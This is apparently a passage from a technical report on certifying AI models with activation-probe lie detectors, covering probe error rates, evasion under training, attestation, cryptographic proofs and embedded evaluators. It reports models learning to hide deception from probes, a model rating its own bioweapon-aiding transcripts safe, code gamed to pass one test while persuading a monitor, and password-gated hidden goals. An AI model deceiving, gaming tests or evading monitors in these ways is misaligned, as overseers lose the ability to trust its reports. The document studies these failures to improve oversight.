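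Almost all of the answers from the dishonest GRPO model in the table scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored much higher than truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of the lies but also raised more false alarms. The activations therefore still contained a useful signal, but a certificate that used the old threshold would have guaranteed the honesty of a model that lied in nine answers out of ten.

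### Larger models

In a July 2026 follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, researchers repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. Cundy and Gleave were on the team, so this is not an independent replication. The main measure was *undetected deception*, the share of answers that were deceptive and that the probe missed at a fixed threshold. When the probe caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest.

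The trend is favourable, but 14% is still one answer in seven, and the largest model was trained only once. The trend was clear only where the probe caught at least 80% of lies. Larger models also tended to start out more honest, which explains part of the improvement.

Probes combined high detection rates with few false alarms only when they were trained on similar data. A probe trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged less than 3% of truthful answers at a 90% detection rate, except on the smallest models. A probe trained on another collection of lies wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful answers on the Qwen models, and about half on Llama 8B at a 99% detection rate.

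The measured honesty of a trained model also depends on the judge's instructions. Both studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. For a Llama 8B model trained with a probe that caught 70% of lies, GPT-4o rated 57.5% of answers as deceptive under the 2025 instructions and 74% under stricter ones. The gap was much smaller for the original model. A human checked the 33 answers on which the two sets of instructions disagreed and called 28 of them deceptive. Many of these misled by omission, which the 2025 instructions often missed, so the 2025 figures may understate how deceptive the trained models were. An integrator who checks only for false statements could therefore mistake a model that has learned to mislead by omission for one that has become honest.

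### Lies that nobody asked for

The probes in the follow-up had AUROCs of 0.94 on Llama 8B and 0.98 on Llama 70B. These figures combine lies the researchers instructed the model to tell with spontaneous lies, which it told without instruction. Only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive answers from the 8B model were spontaneous, and 122 of the 2,928 from the 70B model. A probe that recognised every instructed lie but guessed on the spontaneous ones would still have an AUROC of about 0.95 on the 8B model and 0.98 on the 70B model.

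*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports a paired AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a deceptive answer higher than the truthful answer to the same question. It was between 0.90 and 1.00 for instructed lies but between 0.53 and 0.72 for spontaneous lies, at worst little better than chance (0.50). At the threshold used, the probe flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies on the 8B model and 2% on the 70B model.

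One possible reason is that a probe trained on instructed lies learns to recognise the instruction. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that one type of probe detected whether a model was working under deceptive instructions, not whether it had deceived anyone. Instructions also change how often models lie. In one low-trust setting of *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lied 9% of the time when lying was merely useful and 88% when the prompt told it to deceive. That prompt also included a deceptive role and worked examples, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

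According to the paper that reports the paired test, the result is not strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. One deceptive answer about the safety of donated goods disclosed a security failure in nearly the same words as the truthful answer, and the probe's scores for the two answers were within 0.01 of each other. Some of these cases may be closer to labeling errors than to missed lies.

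Other work suggests that probes can detect spontaneous deception if they are trained on it. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 70B. A probe trained on spontaneous deception detected it with an AUROC of 0.981, compared with 0.918 for the best probe trained on instructed deception. However, one independent researcher did this study on one model, using scenarios written by a language model. The AUROCs also compare answers across different scenarios, which is easier than the paired test if the model lies more often in some scenarios than in others.

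The weakness matters for training because the lies a developer most wants to remove are spontaneous. At a detection rate of 9%, the average reward for lying under Cundy and Gleave's scheme is 2 − 3 × 0.09 = 1.73, compared with 1 for honesty. The model would gain from lying even if it never learned which lies the probe misses. Neither study trained a model on spontaneous lies alone, so this is a prediction from the reward formula.

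### Stronger training pressure

In both studies the probe affected only the labels, and it read the original model's activations as that model processed each answer. The model in training could therefore lower the probe's scores only by writing different text. A developer can apply more pressure by making those scores part of the reward.

Training models against probes has had mixed results. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* cites experiments in which models learned to hide deception from the probe, although a strong enough KL penalty or probe penalty prevented this. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a study in which a probe stayed largely reliable after its score was used in training, as long as the training did not backpropagate through the probe. Probe design also matters. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During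 RL* (2026) used probes to discourage models from exploiting flaws in how tasks are scored, and some designs tried early in that work became easy to evade as training continued.

Keeping a probe out of training does not guarantee that it will work. In experiments, researchers have trained models to evade activation monitors that were not used in that training, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of December 2025*.

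### Users who adapt

Users can try to evade a probe without changing the model. Someone whose request triggers an alarm can try a different request, and a compromised component in a composed system can do the same. An attack is *adaptive* if the attacker adjusts it to the defence.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that their techniques for detecting harmful requests do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. They cite other work arguing that such a reduction may be impossible, and they suggest combining probes with measures aimed at user accounts. A certificate could include the probe's miss rate on a fixed set of attacks, but that rate might not hold once attackers adapt.

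There is even less evidence about lie detectors. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute acknowledge that they did not test their detectors under adversarial pressure. The detectors' performance dropped sharply on models trained to lie, even though nobody had trained those models to evade detection. They suggest that stronger claims may require contests in which one team trains models to evade the detectors and another tries to catch those models.

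### What a certificate should require

A certificate that relies on a probe should state whether the developer used that probe in training, or a close relative of it, which might be a probe trained on the same examples or built by the same method. It must also disclose indirect uses. Cundy and Gleave point out that giving labellers a probe-based deception alarm amounts to the procedure they studied. Choosing between versions of a model by their probe scores also favours versions that score low, whatever the reason. If the developer did use a probe, the integrator needs to know its detection rate at the time, the training method and the strength of any KL penalty, since the honest and dishonest models differed in these respects.

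The developer should also hold back at least one probe from training, as Cundy and Gleave recommend. If the training probe comes to raise few alarms while the held-back probe still raises many, the model has probably learned to evade the training probe. If both raise few alarms, the model may be honest or may evade both. The held-back probe loses its independence if the developer keeps retraining the model until it passes that probe.

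An independent party should therefore test the finished model on questions whose answers the testers know, and judge the model's answers without using the probe. The test should include situations that tempt the model to lie without instructing it to, and the judges should look for misleading omissions. The testers can then run the probe on the same answers to measure how many lies it catches after training.

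An outsider can verify only some of this:

| Requirement | With text access only | With access to the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of how probes were used in training | Cannot verify | Cannot verify from the finished model |
| A probe held back by the provider | Cannot verify | Cannot verify, but can build a new probe |
| Independent retest | Can check the model's honesty, but not the probe | Can check both |

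The first two requirements concern the provider's past conduct, and the finished model contains no reliable record of it. An outsider needs separate proof of how the provider trained the model, or has to trust the provider. Building a new probe after training ends avoids part of the problem because the provider can't have used that exact probe, though it may have used a similar one. If the outsider keeps the new probe private, the provider can't use it to train the next version.

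If the provider doesn't disclose whether training used the probe, the integrator should assume it did, and the runtime evidence should stay marked false until an independent party has retested the probe on that version of the model.

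## Who can read the activations when the model belongs to someone else

Most integrators can't retest a probe themselves, because they use other companies' models through an interface that returns only text. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that such a client cannot tell which model wrote a reply, or whether the provider compressed the model more than advertised or cut the answer short. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that the provider may have changed the hidden system prompt or reduced the amount of reasoning. So even if the provider reports a probe's result, the travel service cannot confirm that the probe read the model that wrote the answer.

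Commercial interfaces do not seem to return activations or probe scores. According to Song, a standard interface returns the reply, token counts, the number of cache hits and the service tier. Solberg describes a client of a hosted model as receiving "text and nothing else". Both were writing in November 2026, and neither mentions an interface that returns more. They give general descriptions and do not survey every provider, so there may be exceptions.

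### Why an ideal observer would not need the activations

In principle, a model's activations contain nothing that its text does not. Gao states this as an "information ceiling". Let O be everything an observer can see, including the full input and the reply so far. A fixed model with weights θ computes its activations A from that text by a fixed function:

A = f_θ(O)

Let Y be the fact in question, such as whether the answer is a lie. Then

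I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, the amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about Y once O is known. It is zero because O determines A. Any rule h that turns activations into a verdict can be rewritten as h(f_θ(O)), which is a rule about the text, so the best possible text monitor is at least as good as the best possible probe. This holds even when the model samples its words at random, because the sampled words are part of O.

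Real observers fall short of this ideal. An integrator rarely sees the full input, because the provider may add a system prompt and hide the model's reasoning. The observer would also need enough compute to calculate f_θ(O), which amounts to running the model. A text monitor must approximate the relevant part of that calculation with a different network, while a probe reads the result directly.

The observer must also know θ, and this explains how two models can give the same denial when only one is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues built such a pair, and their probe caught 94% of the false denials and flagged 3% of the honest ones. Suppose an integrator thinks it equally likely that either model is answering. The denial is the same in both cases, so reading it leaves the probability of a lie at 50%. If the probe raises an alarm, the probability becomes

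0.94 / (0.94 + 0.03) ≈ 97%

If it stays silent, the probability falls to about 6%. This is consistent with Gao's result, which holds for a fixed model. When the observer does not know which model is answering, the activations provide information about θ, and so about Y:

I(Y; A | O, θ) = 0, but I(Y; A | O) can be greater than 0

A text monitor can sometimes find the missing evidence elsewhere in the model's output. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that uses the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics but denies having this goal unless the questioner gives a password. A monitor could not detect the goal from the denial alone, but it would probably notice the word if it read enough of the physics answers. It could not detect a hidden goal this way if the goal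 had not yet affected the model's output.

### How much access has helped in practice

In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) measured how much a monitor improves when it can see a deception probe's readings for each token. They called the improvement "weak but encouraging".

Results on related tasks are also mixed. Adding activations to Gao's text classifiers improved detection on two datasets but not on AgentDojo. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given only text, had a slightly lower overall error than Google DeepMind's selected probe. Any gain from adding activations depends on how good the text monitor is, and Gao cautions that a gain does not show that the probe has found hidden intent or information missing from the text.

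FAR.AI's team gives a different reason to use probes, which is that a text monitor must be both capable and trustworthy. The team trained a model that accurately judged the safety of almost all transcripts but always declared safe the ones in which it had helped with biological weapons, even though nothing in those transcripts named their author. Another model wrote code that worked only for the one test case it had been given. It then added an argument that persuaded a small monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, to accept the code, even though the researchers had warned the monitor to look for this trick.

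A linear probe can't collude or be persuaded, since it only computes a weighted sum. But the same team acknowledges that a probe may pick out the wrong representation or generalise worse than a text monitor, which starts with broad knowledge of the world. An integrator with access to activations should keep its text monitor and add a probe.

### Four ways to obtain a verdict

An integrator can rely on the provider's own probe, run an open-weight model itself, rely on an evaluator inside the provider, or ask for technical proof that a named probe ran. The table lists two kinds of technical proof separately, attested hardware and cryptographic proof, because they differ in overhead and in what the integrator must trust.

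| Arrangement | What crosses the company boundary | What the integrator must trust | Main cost | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider reports a verdict | One verdict per answer | The provider | Very little computation | That the probe ran, and its accuracy |
| Integrator runs an open-weight model | The weights, once | Its own machines and tests | Hosting the model | How the developer trained the model |
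| Evaluator works inside the provider | A report | The evaluator, and the provider's disclosures to it | Months of expert work | Which model is answering today |
| Attested hardware | A verdict and a signature | The chip maker and the attested software | Some loss of speed | The probe's accuracy |
| Cryptographic proof | A verdict and a proof | The proof system and its code | Dozens of times the original computation | The probe's accuracy |

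### The provider's own verdict

A provider that runs a probe on its own model can send the verdict with each answer. The verdict is a single true or false, so it discloses very little. This suits the design of ConSerts, because Schneider and colleagues wanted certificates to be able to leave out details to protect a manufacturer's intellectual property.

However, the provider has a motive to report "true", since every alarm lowers the guarantee it can offer for its product. It could raise the threshold, run the probe on only part of the traffic, or report "true" whenever the probe crashes. The integrator would see the same reassuring verdicts in each case.

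An integrator can test a probe's verdicts without reading any activations by sending the model a mix of honest tasks and conversations that lead it to lie, then counting the alarms on each. This measures the service as the customer receives it, whatever the provider runs behind the interface. However, the test can overstate how well the probe works, because lies produced on request are easier to detect than spontaneous ones. The provider could also recognise the test conversations or change the probe afterwards.

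### An open-weight model on the integrator's machines

An integrator who downloads a model can read every activation, train its own probe and choose its own threshold. It can also hash the weights to confirm that the model has not changed since the last test. But it cannot tell from the weights whether the developer trained the model against a similar probe.

The integrator must pay for machines and staff to run them, and it gives up every model available only through a provider's interface. It can also read the activations of only one component, since the travel service would still receive only text from the payment agent. If the travel service passed its probe's result to an airline, the airline would in turn have to trust the travel service.

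Renting the machines involves another party, whoever controls the host computer. Without special protection, that party can read the prompts, the replies and the model's weights, as Asad and Grunseid (2026) note in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

### Evaluators inside the provider

An independent evaluator can test a closed model's probe at the provider's site and publish the result without releasing the activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes white-box access for outsiders as "highly limited" and says access in general depends on the developer's discretion.

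On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, this was the first step in his plan to slow AI development. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Under an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions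 in narrow categories, and METR may publicly dispute those redactions. Other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

The exclusion of architecture matters for probes because anyone who receives raw activations from every layer can count the layers and the numbers in each vector, which are both part of the architecture. METR might therefore have to work with probe scores from Anthropic's tools instead of raw activations. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, so the exclusion may not be absolute.

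OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a separate task:

- **Apollo Research** will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them aligned or under control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will spend four months on this, and that one question is whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable.
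- **METR** will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and will examine whether OpenAI's monitoring recognises such behaviour.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- **Goodfire**, which specialises in interpreting the internals of models, will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task. The list includes model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data and monitoring systems. An assessor with a checkpoint and the necessary tools could train a new probe on a closed model, which an ordinary customer can't do.

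NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had promised "employee level" access and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz concludes that the pilot does not meet the commitment, though he welcomes it and the choice of evaluators. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, and can speak only to employees OpenAI selects. OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual-property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable.

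An integrator needs to know how often a specific probe misses lies and raises false alarms on a specific version of a model. None of these projects promises results that specific. METR's assessment of OpenAI's monitoring comes closest, but its scope was still under discussion in November. OpenAI can also limit which supporting evidence Apollo publishes, and without that evidence an integrator may not be able to tell whether a result applies to its own use.

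Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, which experts cited by Reuters consider a threat to independence. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least tell which questions it answered and which it could not investigate.

### Attested hardware

An evaluator's report describes the model the evaluator tested, but the provider may serve a customer a different one. Attestation can address this by having the hardware sign a statement about what it is running. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area of a machine that the machine's operator cannot read or alter.

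Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use this technology to show that an agent's developer ran a particular safety check. A public program contains the check and controls everything that goes into and out of the agent. The hardware computes a hash m of this program when it loads. For each input x and reply r, the program also computes

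d = Hash(x, r)

The hardware signs a document containing m, the hash of the program it ran, and d, a value computed from the conversation. The user checks the signature, compares m with the hash of the published program, and recomputes d. If everything matches, the published program handled this input and produced this reply, and the agent's own code can stay private. To cover a probe, the program would also have to include the probe's verdict in d.

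Including the verdict is important because ordinary attestation certifies which software is installed, but not what the device goes on to compute (*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices*, 2026). *Proof of execution* also certifies that a named function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output.

Jin and colleagues detected all 210 of their simulated attempts to change the check, the signed document or the reply. Replies took 25 to 38% longer, and the machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one. But the agent's language model ran on another company's servers, so the protected program could not read its activations. A probe would require the model itself to run in a protected environment that includes the GPU.

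NVIDIA's recent GPUs support this under the name confidential computing. Measurements of the slowdown differ widely:

- Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a 4 to 8% loss of throughput on H100 GPUs, which shrank as batches and inputs grew.
- Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on one H100 at fixed request rates. Without protection, the GPU produced 17.7% more tokens per second for one model and 21.1% more for the other.
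- Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1 to 3% on the newer B200 GPUs after tuning the software, but 30 to 40% with standard software. They work for a company in this business, Confidential.ai.

None of these tests included a probe. Asad and Grunseid found that each command sent to a protected GPU took about 12 microseconds longer than usual, mostly because of the encrypted connection. A probe that needed its own command for every token would therefore add more delay than its arithmetic alone. Recording the probe's calculation as part of the model's fixed sequence of commands should avoid most of the extra delay, since the same technique removed most of the overhead in their tests.

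The studies measured speed and did not test whether the protection works. Wang and colleagues had Secure Boot, a security feature, switched off. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, warns that attestation reports a system's initial state, so it does not reveal a later break-in. Song objects that attestation also shifts trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that the approach does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

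The provider of a closed model can publish a hash of the weights, and the hardware can confirm that the loaded weights match it, but the hash does not describe how the model behaves. An independent evaluator would have to test the probe on the weights with that hash. The integrator could then confirm that the evaluator tested the same weights that are now running.

### Cryptographic proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a customer that a computation was correct without disclosing its secret inputs. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights W, a short value that prevents it from changing them later without detection. For each reply y to a prompt x, it then proves that

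y = F(W, x, r)

where F is the model's calculation and r is the random seed used to choose words. For a linear probe, the proof would also have to cover the score of an activation vector and its comparison with the threshold. This would add little, since the calculation for one vector takes a few thousand multiplications while the model itself takes billions. The expensive part is proving that the vector came from the committed model.

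Proving has quickly become faster but is still slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a time of 803 seconds for an earlier system, zkLLM, to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Solberg's system, Sable, proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. This is still 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. The proof is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

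Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable is suitable only for open models. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, but according to Song, proving takes about 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary deployment needs to read the same text.

Both systems prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because rounding in ordinary calculations varies with the hardware and the workload. In Solberg's test, the whole-number version chose the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. If a provider serves the original, the proof therefore covers a different version from the one users receive. The whole-number version's activations may also differ, so a threshold set on the original would need to be tested again. Duan's finding that compression rarely harms a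 probe is encouraging, but it does not replace that test.

Song proposes to prove only a random sample of the calculations that the provider performs. With the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the work and still pass. Sampling also works badly for probes because it favours the parts of a calculation that take the most compute. If a probe accounted for one ten-thousandth of the compute, the 105 random samples that Song takes for each group of calculations would include it only about 1% of the time, so the proof would have to check the probe every time.

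*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a different method, which commits to all of a 7-billion-parameter model's activations in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a few for inspection. zkLLM needed 388 seconds for a full proof on the same model. But the inspection discloses some activations and weights, which the provider of a closed model may refuse to allow.

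Other lightweight checks compare fingerprints of the activations or run the model again with the same seed. Song notes that these work for someone who has the weights, the full context and the seed. An evaluator inside the provider might have all three, but an ordinary customer does not.

### A correct run of an inaccurate probe

Attestation and cryptographic proofs can both show that a specific probe read a specific model and gave a certain verdict, but not that the verdict was correct. Jin and colleagues' safety check for harmful content, Llama Guard 3, detected only 54% of unsafe cases, and only 59% of its alarms were correct, yet every signed document from that check could be valid. A proof would also verify for each of the 38 cases in which one of Gao's probes failed to detect that an agent had carried out a planted instruction.

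Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting their system as proof of safety. They add that a malicious developer can study a public check and design an agent to get past it. A provider can do the same with a private check, because it has its own probe and can test different versions of a model against that probe before release.

### Why providers refuse access

**Theft of the model** is the most technical of the providers' concerns. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) considers white-box access the riskiest kind because activations and gradients (which show how changing each weight would affect the output) make a model easier to reverse-engineer. An attacker might recover internal parameters or even weights. The paper recommends that evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's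 servers.

Sharing activations discloses far more data than sharing a verdict. A model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, stored in two bytes per number, produces about 377 kilobytes of activations per token. A reply of 1,000 tokens would therefore come with about 377 megabytes of activations, while a Boolean verdict on the whole reply is one bit.

Letting customers submit their own linear probes would not necessarily keep the activations hidden from them. If the interface returned exact scores, a customer could submit 4,096 suitably chosen sets of weights and calculate an entire activation vector from the results. Returning only true or false and limiting the number of probes would slow such an attack, but would also make the interface less useful for developing new probes.

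**Trade secrets** are a broader concern. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers information about its computing resources and training commercially sensitive and thinks some of its safety information could help malicious actors. The company withholds its architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. One of Reuters' sources said that information a company treats as crucial intellectual property may also be relevant to a model's risks.

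**User privacy** is a good reason to withhold other customers' activations, since a model computes them from what those customers wrote. It is a weaker reason to withhold the activations for an integrator's own requests, although those activations might reveal the provider's hidden system prompt. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents confidential computing as a way to secure both users' data and the company's model weights, so a provider might adopt the hardware for its own reasons and later use it to attest a probe.

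These concerns justify withholding raw activations, but not a probe's error rates. Publishing those rates could help attackers slightly, but it would not reveal the weights, the architecture or anyone's conversations.

### Who has tested probes on closed models

The most detailed published results for probes on closed models come from the models' owners, Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). These results concern harmful requests or harmful content, not lies. Most of the larger tests of lie detectors used open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, whose activations any researcher can read.

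This division follows from who has access and does not mean that the companies' figures are wrong, but a company can decide which results to publish. FAR.AI's team suggests that AI companies may have unpublished evidence about how well their monitoring works at scale. An integrator who wants to use a closed model must therefore choose between error rates that the seller measured on a different task and independent error rates for lie detection that researchers measured on a different model.

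## Writing a probe into a certificate

Suppose a company's purchasing agent asks another firm's model to compare suppliers' offers and places an order based on the answer. Even if the company knows a probe's error rates and can reliably obtain the probe's verdicts, it still has to decide what a verdict allows the agent to do. The certificate below is an untested illustration, and its sums of money are invented.

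### What monitors of other neural networks have justified

Engineers have already put statistical monitors of neural networks into ConSerts. *Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) describes three search-and-rescue drones from SESAME, an EU research project. A monitor called SafeML compares each drone's recent camera images with a reference set from its neural network's training images. The less alike the two sets are, the less confidence the network's output deserves. A ConSert for vision-based localisation takes SafeML's result and the camera's health as inputs. Its output goes to a ConSert for navigation, which helps determine whether the drone continues its mission, holds its position, returns to base or makes an emergency landing.

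A second monitor, DeepKnowledge, is more like an activation probe. It analyses the activations of the network that detects people in the images and estimates how uncertain the detection is. For the test, the researchers assumed an uncertainty limit of 90%. At high altitude the monitors' output exceeded this limit, so the drone descended. Uncertainty then fell to about 75%, and accuracy rose to 99.8%. The uncertainty score is not a probability of error, since a network with 99.8% accuracy is not wrong 75% of the time. The results include no miss rate or false-alarm rate for either monitor, so they are a precedent for the design but provide little evidence of its reliability.

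The alarm in that test justified only a change of altitude, which took some time and gave the network better pictures. A purchasing agent could do something similar by fetching the price directly from the supplier's website.

The same project also used an estimate to let a drone keep flying after its battery developed a fault, because the estimated probability of failure was still below a limit of 0.9. The drone completed the mission, and availability was about 91% instead of 80%. But a limit that high would be hard to defend if a crash could injure someone.

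Schneider and colleagues describe a more cautious use in their work on dynamic risk management. If uncertainty rises about what one truck's sensors detect, its platoon (a group of trucks driving close together) could increase the distance between vehicles. The researchers note that uncertainty estimates are often high enough to trigger countermeasures too frequently, and that combining estimates from several points in time can help. They accept such monitors as outer layers around the simple mechanism responsible for safety. For the purchasing agent, that mechanism could be a spending limit enforced by the payment service.

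### Three moments for a check

Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, derive a ConSert for a truck platoon from a conventional safety case. Engineers complete the hazard analysis and most of the argument in advance, so the only activities left for run time are matching guarantees with demands and monitoring the runtime evidence. In Fraunhofer IESE's *Safety Engineering Lifecycle with ConSerts*, when machines join, software first checks that their ConSerts are compatible and only then deploys the monitors.

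A probe needs the same separation. When the purchasing agent connects to the model, the model has not started the task, so the probe has no activations to read yet. The agent's software can still check that a probe is present, that the probe and model versions match the certificate, and that the calibration record covers this role, these tools and tasks of this length. It can also send test prompts with known answers.

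Testing a probe on ten known lies would probably show if it had stopped working altogether, but ten are too few to show a moderate decline. If the detection rate had dropped from 73% to 50%, the probe would still catch seven or more of the ten lies about 17% of the time. Comparing the probe's exact scores on fixed prompts with those in the calibration record is more sensitive, because even a small change to the model would probably shift the scores.

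The next check comes before each action that the company cannot easily undo, such as paying a supplier or sending out confidential data. By then the model has written its recommendation, so the provider can run the probe on the activations that produced it. This is the only point at which a verdict can take account of the task itself and still prevent the harm. The check has to cover every answer that the action depends on, because the model may have misreported a price twenty messages earlier. It also needs a deadline, after which the software treats a late verdict as missing.

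After the task, the company has the invoice and the goods, and time to use a slower monitor or a human reviewer. It can compare what the model said about prices and stock with what turned out to be true. It cannot stop a payment that has already gone through, but it can withdraw the higher guarantee from later tasks and add the new cases to the calibration record. However, an invoice can show only that a statement was false, not that the model believed it to be false.

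### What a silent probe is worth

A certificate that grants a guarantee when the probe raises no alarm relies on the probe's silence. Let d be the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, both per task. A deceptive task passes silently with probability 1 − d and an honest one with probability 1 − f, so

odds of deception after silence = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

The table applies this formula to three detection rates, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in each case.

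| Detection rate | Silence divides the odds by | Risk after silence if it was 1 in 100 | Risk after silence if it was 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 25 | 1 in 2,450 | 1 in 247,000 |
| 73.2% | 3.7 | 1 in 367 | 1 in 37,000 |
| 5.3% | 1.05 | 1 in 104 | 1 in 10,500 |

The first two rates are for the same linear probe, which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built to detect deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, they reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the published code, which set the threshold using scores for single tokens instead of whole responses. After they corrected it, detection fell to 73.2%. An integrator who relied on the original figure would have treated the probe's silence as almost seven times stronger evidence against deception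 than it was, because the probe missed 26.8% of deceptive responses rather than 4%.

The third rate comes from AgentDojo, where Gao's main probe caught two of the 38 cases in which an agent carried out a planted instruction. Carrying out a planted instruction is different from deception, but the result shows that the absence of an alert can be weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

An alarm from the probe with the 73.2% detection rate multiplies the odds of deception by 73, while the absence of an alarm divides them by only 3.7. The probe therefore provides much stronger evidence for restricting the system than for permitting it to act. Eliminating false alarms would prevent interruptions to honest work, but it would raise the divisor only from 3.69 to 3.73. The safety of the work that the system lets through depends on the detection rate.

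If a probe cannot detect a certain kind of lie, it will miss it on every reading, so five readings without an alarm are no stronger evidence of honesty than one. Treating the misses as independent would overstate that evidence, because five such readings would then cut the estimated odds of deception by a factor of about 690. A certificate should therefore count the absence of an alarm only once per task, using a detection rate measured on whole tasks.

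The factor by which a probe's silence lowers the odds of a lie also has to come from a test with enough known lies. Passing the 14-lie retest supports a claim of 80% detection, which makes the factor about 5. To support a claim of 96%, the probe would have to catch all of 74 independent lies.

### Comparison with industrial safety equipment

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, already gives engineers a scale of four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions that sometimes fail. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the failure limits for equipment that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown valve. The testing and certification company Intertek (2026) lists different limits, in dangerous failures per hour, for equipment in frequent or continuous use.

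| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour in frequent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A probe that misses 4% of lies would fall within the range for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, for equipment that rarely acts. At a 26.8% miss rate, the same probe does not reach that level, and the AgentDojo probe falls far short of it.

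Even the 4% miss rate would not earn a probe a SIL 1 rating. A probe that checks every answer is in frequent use, so the limit that applies is an hourly failure rate. Suppose the agent acts on 100 answers an hour and one in 10,000 is deceptive. The probe would then let through 0.0004 deceptive answers an hour, which is 40 times the upper limit for SIL 1. The comparison is rough, since the standard counts equipment failures, not missed cases.

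The calculations also concern random hardware faults, such as a valve that sticks. Engineers know how often these faults occur, and they test regularly to find and repair them. A probe's misses are not random in this way, because it may miss the same kind of lie every time. A model or an attacker might also adapt to the probe.

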